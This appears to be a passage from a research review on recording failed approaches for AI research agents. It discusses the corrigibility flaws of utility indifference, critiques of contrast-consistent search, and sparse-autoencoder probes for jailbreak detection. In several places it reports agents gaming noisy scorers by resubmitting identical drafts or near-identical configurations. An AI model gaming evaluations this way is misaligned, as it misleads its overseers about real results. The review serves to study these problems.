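Another task, repairing a model's damaged embeddings, gives unusually direct evidence of a repeated failure. After 19 minutes, the agent without the record tried to recover the original order of the entries, failed and gave up. At 350 minutes it tried again, having forgotten the failure. The other agent's record marked this approach as a dead end.

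On the remaining two tasks, the agent with the record started faster but finished behind. One task was to write a fast program for calculating cumulative sums. The agent with the record stayed with a recommended design, while the agent without the record kept redesigning its program and thought of compressing the input into 8-bit numbers, an idea not in the record. The other task was to build a language model from a restricted set of operations. The agent with the record tried one listed architecture after another, but none beat a simpler one. The agent without the record spent all eight hours tuning a single architecture.

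Liu and colleagues repeated these two tasks with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, and this time the record helped. On the cumulative-sum task, where lower scores are better, the agent scored 0.27 with the record and 0.64 without it. On the language-model task, it scored 0.73 with the record and 1.03 without it. The researchers suggest that a list of existing strategies helped the older model more because it was less able to come up with its own. They propose labelling each entry with the model that made the attempt, so that a stronger model can give less weight to advice it may no longer need.

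The results appear to come from one pair of runs per task and model, so chance could explain some of the reversals. The record contained advice on what to try as well as failures, and the agent followed that advice in the two tasks where the newer model fell behind. The study does not show that warnings about dead ends caused the model to fall behind.

### Failure records for proofs

Mathematicians can often say exactly where an approach failed, for example by giving a counterexample to a lemma. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research system that uses such information. Some agents propose proof strategies and others try to refute them. A curator then saves useful theorems, references, observations and failed approaches in a shared directory. For each failed approach, the curator records what the agents tried, exactly where it failed and the conditions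 under which a variant might still work.

The system's instructions also tell the critic to treat a program that fails to run as missing evidence and not as a counterexample, since confusing the two is a common source of false dead ends. The critic may mark a claim as false only if it has a valid argument or a reproducible test. It can also conclude that a route needs repair or a weaker claim.

Lin and colleagues' system, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, proved 54.0% of the theorems in a benchmark, compared with 30.3% for the model alone. The system keeps records of its failures, but it also generates many candidates, criticises them, divides proofs into parts and repairs them. Lin and colleagues did not test it without those records, so the gain could come from any of these steps.

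The evidence for the records is a single case study, in which Colosseum worked without internet access on a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. OpenAI had already reported a counterexample found by one of its models. Over 15 rounds of exploration, Colosseum carried forward partial results, objections and failed attempts, and arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's argument. This shows that a system can work productively with such records, but the study included no run without them for comparison.

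Anthropic's August 2026 work on the then-unproved Riemann hypothesis has the same limitation. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic reports that Claude tried 650 ideas in its first session and none worked. In a second session, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents and raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

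Claude's own account of the campaign, published by Anthropic, has a section entitled "Starting over, with a ledger of failures". A commentary, *Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens* (2026), describes this ledger as a list of 106 routes that had produced something useful before failing. According to the commentary, each entry recorded where and why the route got stuck, what still held and what would justify reopening it, and Claude checked the list before looking for new directions. One partial result later filled a gap in a different route. The ledger may have contributed to the second session's success, but that session also explored the problem much more deeply.

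### Training a model on failed reactions

A system can also learn from failures during training, instead of reading about them before each experiment. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) tried this with a model that predicts the product of a chemical reaction.

The researchers started with a model already trained on reactions in US patents and compared two ways of improving it. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on successful reactions only. The second trained a classifier to tell successful reactions from failed ones, then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for predictions that the classifier labeled successful. The table shows how often each version predicted the correct product.

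| Reactions available | Fine-tuning on successes | Reinforcement learning with successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 successes and 748 failures | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 successes and 748 failures | 68.5% | 63.2% |

Failures helped when successes were scarce, but with ten times as many successes, ordinary training on those successes worked better. The extra successes also helped much more than the failures did, raising the accuracy of ordinary training by almost 14 points.

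The researchers created the 748 failures by moving a halogen atom to the wrong place in a known product; no chemist had observed them. Creating the failures this way guaranteed that every label was correct, which would not be guaranteed in a record of real research failures.

Toniato and colleagues also used a dataset of real experiments, counting a reaction as a failure if its yield was 1% or less. When few successes were available, reinforcement learning raised validation accuracy from 61.0% to 64.4%. On the test set, the share of reactions with the correct answer among the model's top ten predictions rose from 42.7% to 44.1%. On this dataset, reinforcement learning also helped slightly when all the successes were available, raising validation accuracy from 87.7% to 89.1%.

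These results support keeping data on failures, but they are weaker evidence about how an agent would use a description of a failed research approach. The reactions were hundreds of similar examples of one narrow task, whereas failures in alignment research are fewer and more varied. Training also encodes the failures in the model's weights, where a user cannot inspect the conditions of a single entry or withdraw it if it turns out to be wrong.

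Lin and colleagues suggest using rejected proof strategies as training data for future models. They say the main difficulty is deciding which steps deserve credit or blame, because a successful result does not show which earlier choices led to it.

### What a failure record should contain

Agents can repeat a failed approach even when they have a written record of the failure. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent with written instructions not to test training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) again because it caused overfitting. The agent still tested it at least six times, usually on the grounds that the context had changed.

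Wang's rule might not have prevented this, because "the context has changed" is a reason for rejecting a failure record, and sometimes a good one. Claude Opus 5 set a record in the nanoGPT speedrun by returning to a setting it had rejected under an earlier recipe. An agent can tell whether the reason is good only if the failure record describes the conditions under which the original attempt failed. If an entry gave the dataset size and the existing measures against overfitting, the agent or an automated monitor could check whether either had changed.

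A useful record would therefore contain more than a verdict:

| Part of the record | What to include |
|---|---|
| Attempt | The general approach, the version tested, and links to the code and logs |
| Result | What the agent measured, how many times it ran the test, and whether the baseline performed as expected |
| Cause | The suspected cause and the evidence for it, with "unknown" as a permitted answer |
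| Conditions | The data, models, settings, computing power and time limit |
| Partial results | Anything that worked or remains true despite the failure |
| Reason to retry | The change that would justify another attempt |
| Alternative | A suggestion for what to do instead, marked as tested or untested |
| History | Who or what wrote the entry, the date, and any later corrections |

Keeping the alternative separate from the result would make clear which part is evidence and which is advice. It would also let researchers test the effect of each separately, which neither Wang nor Liu and colleagues did.

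The record also has to reach the agents that might repeat a failure. *Organon* (2026) describes a system in which agents improve programs by editing earlier versions. For one programming-contest problem, the system gave each agent a list of edits already tried on the version it was about to change. Five of ten attempts still repeated one idea within a single line of descent, so the system extended the list to cover all of a version's ancestors. Four agents on different branches then pursued the same idea, and the system added a check across the whole run. The repeated ideas had not necessarily failed, but a list of failures limited to one version or its ancestors would have the same gaps.

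On another problem, the system built its memory from the first line of each agent's report. Every report began with the same standard text about verification, so for a time the memory contained nothing useful.

A model can easily catch an obvious repeat of a failed approach once it has the relevant entry in front of it. In each of 23 research packages, Liu and colleagues planted a claim recommending an approach that the same package listed as a dead end. An AI auditor flagged all 23 claims, but in 22 cases it didn't lower the package's score as much as its instructions required. The researchers concluded that language models should list problems and a fixed rule should calculate the verdict.

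Correcting a record of failures may be harder than writing it. *EvoScientist* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a language model to read a proposal and its experiment report, decide whether to record a failed direction, and extract lessons for later agents. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) examined this system and DeepScientist, which also stores failed directions. Neither system has shown that a correction to a recorded finding reaches the later conclusions that relied on it. Deleting a wrong entry would not be enough if other agents had already used it to reject related approaches. Those decisions would each need a link back to the entry so that someone could find and reconsider them.

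## Three failed alignment approaches and what a record of each should say

Utility indifference, contrast-consistent search and sparse autoencoders are well-known ideas from alignment research that each disappointed their supporters in a different way. They show how hard it is to describe a failure without overstating it. They are illustrations, not observed cases of AI systems repeating a failure.

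### Utility indifference

Most goals give an AI system a reason to resist shutdown, because a system that is off cannot pursue them. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person ready to set off explosives that would destroy an AI if it turned against humanity. A very capable AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong's remedy is to make the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it gains nothing by preventing it.

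Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analysed a version of this idea for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. Soares and colleagues wanted to combine them so that the agent would:

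- shut down when someone presses the button
- not prevent anyone from pressing it
- not cause anyone to press it
- make sure that any new agents it builds also obey the button
- otherwise pursue its normal goal

Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down is worth 4, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent expects 7. If it can disable the button at a cost of 1, it gets 9 for certain, so it disables the button. Utility indifference adds a correction to the value of shutdown:

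f = E[U_N | button not pressed] − E[U_S | button pressed]

Here f is 10 − 4 = 6, so shutdown is now worth 4 + 6 = 10. The agent expects 10 whatever the programmers do, and disabling the button would only reduce that by 1, to 9.

The problem is that the agent recalculates the correction for every action it considers. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery, and the extra effort of making the machinery obey the shutdown button would lower its utility by 0.1. If it skips this step and someone presses the button, the machinery will keep running, which has a utility of −100 under U_S.

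| Agent's choice | Value if nobody presses | Value of shutdown | Correction | Corrected value of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 0.1 to make the machinery obey | 9.9 | 4 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Skip this step | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

The correction fully compensates the agent for the damage from a broken button, so the agent skips the step that would keep the button working. Soares and colleagues proved that this holds however little utility the agent would give up by taking the step, and however bad the result of skipping it. An agent with this utility function won't give up even 0.1 units of utility to keep its button working.

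They also found that the agent has a reason to arrange its own shutdown after bad luck. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected value is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected value given no press is then 10, and the correction raises the value of shutdown to match. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though pressing the button doesn't change how the coin lands.

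Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might fix the coin problem. The neglected button seemed harder to fix, because the compensation that causes the neglect is central to the method. They traced the neglect to a conflict between two of their requirements. An agent that behaves exactly like a normal maximiser until someone presses the button cannot also give up utility to keep the button working.

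These results apply to one formula. Soares and colleagues note that Armstrong's own version avoids the neglected button, although it still leads the agent to take bad gambles. They suspected that no simple combination of the two utility functions would meet all five requirements, but they did not prove it.

Later proposals change the premises. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose making shutdown an AI's only final goal, which abandons indifference. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent that valued shutdown too highly might manipulate people into pressing the button, and Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem. Another proposal is to train agents to prefer one future to another only when they run for the same length of time in both. Unlike the agent in the 2015 proofs, such an agent does not rank every outcome on a single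 scale.

A literature search could easily give the wrong impression of this. A search for "utility indifference" would probably find Armstrong's paper and *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment. The entry opens by defining the research goal, which includes an AI that wants to preserve its switch. A reader who mistook this goal for what the method achieves would credit the method with a property that the 2015 formula lacks. The abstract of *Corrigibility* does not use the term "utility indifference". It describes the problem as "wide-open", which could lead an idea generator that read only abstracts to propose the same formula again.

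A short record could read:

Soares and colleagues' 2015 formula raises the value of shutdown to match the value of continuing. The agent then has no reason to spend resources on pressing or blocking its shutdown button, but it also has no reason to spend them on keeping the button working. It may also arrange its own shutdown after bad luck. The proofs assume an agent that maximises expected utility under this exact formula. A new proposal should name the premise it changes and show what resources the agent would then spend on maintaining the button.

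### Contrast-consistent search

A language model may write something false even when it has internal information that points to the truth. For example, it may imitate a common misconception, or its training may have rewarded answers that merely looked right. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a "truth direction" in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They wanted a method that could be trained without correct answers, since people may not have them for questions beyond human ability.

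Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activation for each kind of ending, so that the words "Yes" and "No" do not dominate. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, to give each statement a probability of being true. The probe minimises

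L = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min[p(yes), p(no)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalises hedging. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after adjusting for their bias towards particular answers, and a probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues added wrong answers to the prompt to mislead one model, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 80%.

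Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would have this consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of a question can have it. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for every question with an even number of words, and do the reverse for the rest. Its loss would be zero, even though its outputs would not depend on which answers are correct.

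The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that training will find one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In one, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

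In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and CCS predicted that opinion instead of the tone of the review. The prompt also said that everyone always copied Alice's answers, so her opinion was a reasonable guide to what the text would say next. A subtler version showed only that she gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, without stating her answer. Almost half of the probes then followed Alice on companies, and they differed from the others only in their random starting values.

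CCS's results also closely matched those of principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most and ignores consistency between statements. This suggests that CCS's performance came mostly from the contrast pairs and little from its special loss. Farquhar and colleagues accept that contrast pairs may still be useful. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) later tried to fix the method for cases where some other feature stands out more than knowledge does.

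A search should find this failure, because Farquhar and colleagues name CCS in their abstract and state their conclusion plainly. The bigger risk is that a reader will draw a broader conclusion than the paper supports.

One agent in Anthropic's 2026 weak-to-strong study revived CCS, an older technique, for a method that reached a PGR of 0.93. According to Wen and colleagues, the agent trained a CCS probe on each layer of the large model and kept the one with the lowest loss. A CCS probe separates answers into two groups without identifying which group is true, so the agent chose the reading that agreed with most of the small model's labels. It then selected training examples by comparing the probe's answers with those labels. An example was weighted in proportion to the confidence of the more confident source if the two agreed, and given very little weight if they disagreed.

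The flaw that Farquhar and colleagues found is mostly tolerable in this use. If a probe tracked a feature unrelated to the quality of the replies, it would agree with the small model's labels mostly at random, so the selection would be less useful but would not systematically favour wrong labels. A probe that tracked something the small model already overrated, such as length, could do more harm by reinforcing the model's mistakes.

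A later stage of the method has a similar weakness. It rewards the large model for confident predictions that reverse when the two replies swap places. A model that always preferred the longer reply would earn the full reward. The agent had already trained the model on the small model's labels, which probably helped keep it from learning such a rule.

Wen and colleagues give no score for the method without the probe, so nobody can say how much of the 0.93 came from CCS. The result does show that a successful method can include it. If the agent had followed a record that said only "CCS does not work", it might never have built this one. A better record could read:

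Contrast-consistent search finds a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. On Chinchilla 70B, that direction could follow a random word or a character's opinion instead of truth, and results on two T5 models were similar. The method is not reliable enough on its own to determine what a model knows, but it may be useful as one noisy signal alongside labels. Any repair should be tested on prompts with a distracting word or opinion, as well as on ordinary prompts.

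### Sparse autoencoders for detecting harmful intent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations in terms of a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

f = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Here h is the original activation, f is the list of features, ĥ is the reconstruction, and σ sets weak features to zero. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, so researchers hoped that SAEs would make models much easier to understand.

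In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether SAEs were useful in practice. The task was to detect when a user wanted something harmful, including when the prompt contained a jailbreak. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to rely on the relevant concepts and ignore accidental patterns, so that it would keep working on unfamiliar jailbreaks. The baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations.

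They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks. Some of the test prompts made a harmless request about harmful text, such as to repeat it in capital letters. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one.

The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A probe that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Even a linear probe did worse when given the SAE's reconstruction, so the SAE had probably discarded relevant information.

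Smith and colleagues could not tell why. Perhaps harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, or perhaps the SAEs had learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because the researchers had noticed through an SAE feature that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and they fixed this before training either kind of probe. Without the fix, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks.

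The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority, partly because of negative results from other groups. The team wrote that SAEs were not useless and that it was very hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones.

In the comments, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not help a probe generalise, so the result was evidence about the value of relying on a few concepts rather than about SAEs in particular. He thought a fairer test would let people choose which features a probe may use, based on their understanding of those features. A co-author of the post replied that the change in priorities was based on several failures, and that a large gap on an important task still counted against SAEs.

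An automated novelty check that searched only academic papers would probably miss the post, which the team published on a forum because they did not think the work suited a paper. It could find a related conference paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), which also found that SAE probes had no consistent advantage over simple baselines. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels had earlier published a post titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" They later changed the title and added a note that their results were now much more negative. A language model whose training data included the original version but not the revision could still repeat the original conclusion. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* explains how such reversals happened: SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried harder to find a strong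 baseline.

### What has happened to sparse autoencoders since

Google DeepMind had lowered the priority of research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) but had not abandoned it. In December 2025, its *Gemma Scope 2* announced a new set of interpretability tools, including SAEs, for the whole Gemma 3 family.

Results on other tasks have been mixed. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that SAE probes for detecting personal data generalised from synthetic to real data much better than other probes. Smith and colleagues had looked for this advantage and not found it. However, Goodfire is an interpretability company and has an interest in the result.

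Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, used SAE features from Gemma 3 to label the topic of each piece of text as the model wrote it. Classifiers that read the raw activations did equally well only when they were several times larger, so in this case the SAE allowed a smaller monitor but not a more accurate one. Mallagundla and Patel describe the wider evidence on SAE features as contested, and cite work by Gallifant and colleagues in which SAE features beat raw activations on safety classification.

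Researchers have also revisited a negative result on steering, which means changing a model's activations to influence what it writes. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, found that even simple baselines steered models better than SAEs did. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to choose the features and set a separate strength for each one. SAEs then steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but prompting still worked better. The original test therefore partly measured how well people selected and adjusted the features.

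*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) suggests that a possible cause is the SAE's encoder, which computes all the features in one quick step. In a small artificial example, even SAEs trained with the correct answers failed on new combinations of familiar concepts. Linear probes can fail on new combinations too. Sparse coding, which searches for the best features for each input, succeeded in the artificial example. If the same is true of large models, the idea of describing activations with a few features may be sound even if current SAEs are not.

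Linear probes are also less dependable than they looked. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, on an independent set of prompts, linear probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold that suited one dataset did not suit another. These results are compatible with the AUROC above 0.999, because AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, while a working monitor also needs a threshold. Anyone who repeats the comparison should therefore measure false alarms for both kinds of probe.

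None of these studies repeated the March 2025 test with newer SAEs, so its result still stands for the conditions in which the team obtained it. The record could read:

> In March 2025, probes on SAE features were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B when tested on datasets and jailbreaks that were new to the probes. Extra training on chat data closed about half the gap. The cause is unknown. SAE features also helped to find a flaw in the dataset. The result does not cover steering, topic monitoring or personal data. A retest could use newer SAEs or sparse coding on the same unfamiliar prompts, and compare false alarms as well as AUROC.

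### How to check whether an old failure still applies

Researchers can retest contrast-consistent search and sparse autoencoders on a benchmark, but not utility indifference, because its failure was shown by a proof.

| Approach | Evidence of failure | How to check it again | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | A proof about one formula | Compare the proof's premises with the new proposal | A proposal that drops a premise |
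| Contrast-consistent search | A proof, and experiments with distracting prompts | Repeat the experiments with distracting prompts | A way to separate knowledge from other features |
| Sparse autoencoders for harmful intent | A comparison with linear probes | Repeat the comparison with current versions of both | Better SAEs, or weaker results for linear probes |

Researchers could still learn something about utility indifference by training a model with corrected rewards and seeing whether it kept its shutdown button working. If it did, the proof would still be valid, but the model would not be the kind of agent the proof describes. This would be hard to see from a record that listed only the conclusion. An agent using that record also couldn't tell a proposal that avoids the problem from one that restates the old formula in new words.

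When researchers can retest a failed method, its record should identify the test that exposed the failure, because many alignment methods have to work in situations that ordinary test questions do not cover. An agent that ran CCS on Burns and colleagues' original questions would probably get good accuracy again, and might conclude that the method had been wrongly recorded as a failure. The weakness appears only when a prompt contains something else that stands out.

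The record should also state the purpose for which the method failed. Wen and colleagues could check their agent's method against correct answers hidden from the agent. Someone using CCS to find out whether a highly capable model is lying might have no correct answers to check against. The PGR of 0.93 is a good reason to allow CCS as a training signal, but it does not show that CCS reliably detects lies. An agent updating the record after the 2026 result should add the new use and keep the original warning.

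## Arguments for and against requiring records of dead ends

The case for requiring failure records has four premises:

- Agents propose approaches that have already failed.
- The published literature leaves out many of these failures.
- Repeating them is expensive.
- Written records would prevent the repetition without causing greater losses.

The evidence for the gap in the literature is good, since researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results that Franco and colleagues traced. The other premises are easier to dispute, and a critic can accept that the gap exists but deny that it matters.

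Wen and colleagues, who built Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents, propose filling the gap by keeping the agents' full logs, which include every negative result and abandoned setting. Later agents could train on the logs, and researchers could search them before starting something new. Recording the logs takes almost no extra effort, although reading them can take a lot of work.

Chauhan proposes databases of null results that AI systems can search, modelled partly on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials. Each entry would give the hypothesis, protocol, outcome, effect size, confidence interval, source and any preregistration. This format suits an experiment that measured an effect better than it suits the refuted shutdown formula, because a proof has no effect size.

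Chauhan would also have journals and conferences require a "corpus card" for AI-assisted research, listing what the system could search and its null-result coverage:

coverage = negative or null claims in the corpus / all empirical claims in the corpus

An example card for an imaginary chemistry system gives 8%. The figure would show whether a system had access to any failures, but not how many were missing, because unrecorded failures appear in neither count.

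### How often agents repeat failures

No published study appears to have measured how often AI systems re-propose alignment schemes that someone has already refuted. The closest is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests models' research judgement. Experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Their scores yielded 92 pairs of proposals with a clear favourite. Other researchers would pick the favourite an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and most models did about as well as guessing.

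These scores do not measure how often models repeat refuted schemes, because preferring the better proposal is a different skill from knowing that a scheme has been refuted. A direct test could ask models to solve a problem for which a proposed scheme has already been refuted, such as the shutdown problem, and have experts count the answers that restate the scheme without changing any of its premises. The experts would need to do the same count on human proposals for comparison.

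There is better evidence that separate teams of agents repeat one another. Researchers at Arcadia Impact repeated some of their automated alignment projects with a second team of agents, which settled on the same strategies and made the same mistakes. In one project, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, which language models then scored. The first team noticed that identical drafts were scored differently, and began resubmitting unchanged drafts, hoping for a higher score. The second team did the same, although it used a different model and had 16 hours instead of 6.

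A record of the first run might have led the researchers to change the scoring. It probably would not have stopped the agents, who knew that they were repeating themselves. Chen and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their study of ten alignment problems. Of the 39 methods they flagged as cheating, 26 consisted of rerunning the same method in case noise produced a higher score. Failure records address repetition that comes from ignorance, but agents that repeat themselves on purpose need different incentives.

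### Predicting failure without a record

The gap in the literature would matter less if models could predict which ideas will fail. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of ideas from published papers that shared a goal, such as jailbreaking a model. Models read descriptions that left out the results and predicted which idea had scored better on more benchmarks.

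GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on 6,000 pairs of ideas and could search papers published before June 2024. On 1,585 test pairs that each contained at least one newer idea, it was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% before fine-tuning. On 45 pairs about language processing, it scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%.

Picking the better of two ideas does not show whether either is worth pursuing. A smaller test addressed that question more directly. The system had to predict whether each of a set of unpublished ideas from the Stanford execution study would beat its baseline, and it got 21 of 33 right, or 63.6%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 80%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

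*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on the same kind of comparison. When trained with reinforcement learning, the models also explain their predictions coherently. The explanations make the predictions easier to check, although a coherent explanation can still be wrong.

Recent models can predict the results of some machine learning experiments without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 269 ideas for changing the code in eight machine learning competitions. The models saw the current score and the proposed code, and predicted the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction of change for 82% of the ideas. The R² between its predictions and the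 results was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

The predictions had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. The researchers also asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, which may have made it easier to guess whether an idea would raise or lower the score than if all the ideas had aimed to help. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such predictions can help decide which experiments to run first but cannot replace them.

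A model that rejects ideas on its own judgement can also create false dead ends. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether the experiments in 1,099 proposals could properly test their hypotheses. The models approved 74% of the proposals that conference reviewers had considered unsound. When told to reject anything that was not clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but they also approved only 36% of the sound ones, down from 92%. The models judged the design of the experiments, not whether the ideas would work, but a filter this sensitive to its instructions could still discard many good projects.

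The best reply to the case for prediction is that a model predicts much better when it has records. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, including pretraining, mathematics and coding. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each new change would help, then compared its ranking with the real one using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings match.

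| Information given to the model | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Description of the setting only (five settings) | 0.51 |
| Description and earlier experiments from the same setting | 0.77 |
| Description of the setting only (five pretraining settings) | 0.63 |
| Description and experiments from other pretraining settings | 0.73 |

In one setting, the researchers repeated the test with 13 models. The weakest model with records (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62). Records also helped far more than extra reasoning. Raising the reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89.

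The records covered successes as well as failures, so the study doesn't show how much the failures contributed. It does show that records can be useful for judging ideas they don't mention. An agent can use the results of 300 changes to make a reasonable guess about the next one, which it couldn't do with only a list of forbidden ideas.

### When testing again is cheap

The half-hour trials in Chen and colleagues' study cost about $6 each in model use. At that price, an agent may lose little by testing an idea again instead of reading about it. A new test also reflects current conditions, which an old record may not. Several of the best nanoGPT speedrun results came from retesting ideas that had failed under an earlier training recipe.

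Few experiments take so little computing. Those that Wang and colleagues collected took an average of 65 processor-hours, and the ones on reinforcement learning for coding took 407, about 800 times as much as a half-hour trial. Alignment experiments may also come to need more computing. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder problems will appear only when agents work for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably.

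When experiments take a long time to run, a correct record of a dead end is more valuable, but an incorrect one also lasts longer. Some agent will probably repeat a half-hour test and expose a mistake in the record, but when a test takes weeks, people have more reason to trust the old entry and are less likely to find out that it was wrong.

### Whether anyone can use the records

Experiments with records by Wang and by Liu and colleagues had encouraging but mixed results, and Chen and colleagues' ablation could not separate the effect of recorded failures from that of recorded successes. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents share their best program, a log of results, accumulated knowledge and a registry of dead ends. Removing all of these, along with the agents' comments on one another's work, lowered the score on a task about communication between cells from 0.924 to 0.435. The registry's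 own contribution is unknown because it was not removed separately.

*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) isolates the effect a little better. Its system gives each new run lessons from earlier failures. Without them, it completed nine of ten research topics instead of all ten, and its average quality score fell by 0.48. Removing the debate between its agents lowered the score by 1.37. The lessons mainly helped the system avoid known problems and did not improve its best work. Failure records in general would plausibly help in the same limited way, since knowing what to avoid does not supply a better idea.

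Even these benefits depend on someone being able to tell what failed, which was hard to do from Arcadia Impact's long, jargon-filled logs. After one run, a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had stayed focused. But when the team questioned the agents partway through, it learned that one had dropped its own work to copy a competitor. Another had submitted more than ten nearly identical configurations to exploit noise in the score.

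The researcher in charge of the blog-post project made the opposite mistake, dismissing the second run entirely although one agent had spent part of it collecting and analysing data from an online forum. A failure record based on the researcher's impression would have omitted this work. The full log preserved it, but people tend to search a log for what they already expect to find.

Agents could instead write a short record of each attempt as they go, much like the papers that Chen and colleagues' agents had to write before training. Those agents could not edit their papers later, so they could not change what they said they had meant to test once they knew the score. But an agent can only explain a failure after seeing the result, so the explanation needs a separate check against the code and the logs.

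*Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests a way to test whether a summary has kept the important information. Agents would condense a large body of research into a few outputs, and a separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those outputs alone. Researchers could score failure records similarly. If a fresh agent given the record predicts the results of unseen experiments better than an agent without it, the record contains something useful. Wang and colleagues' method already provides most of what this test would need.

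### One error shared by every agent

A shared record can also spread a mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that errors in AI-generated research are likely to be correlated, because agents share weights, training data and methods. If ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, but all rely on the same mistaken assumption about how models behave, they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would. The argument is about overconfident safety assessments, so applying it to failure records is an inference.

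Several copies of one model could make the same coding error, get the same poor result and record it in separate entries that look like independent confirmation. Chauhan uses the term "ghost evidence accumulation" for a similar process in the scientific literature, in which AI systems cite earlier AI-written work as if it were independent evidence.

Sharing can cause losses even when the agents' errors are independent. Suppose that each agent has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good idea. If five agents test it without seeing one another's results, the chance that all five reject it is

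0.2⁵ = 0.00032

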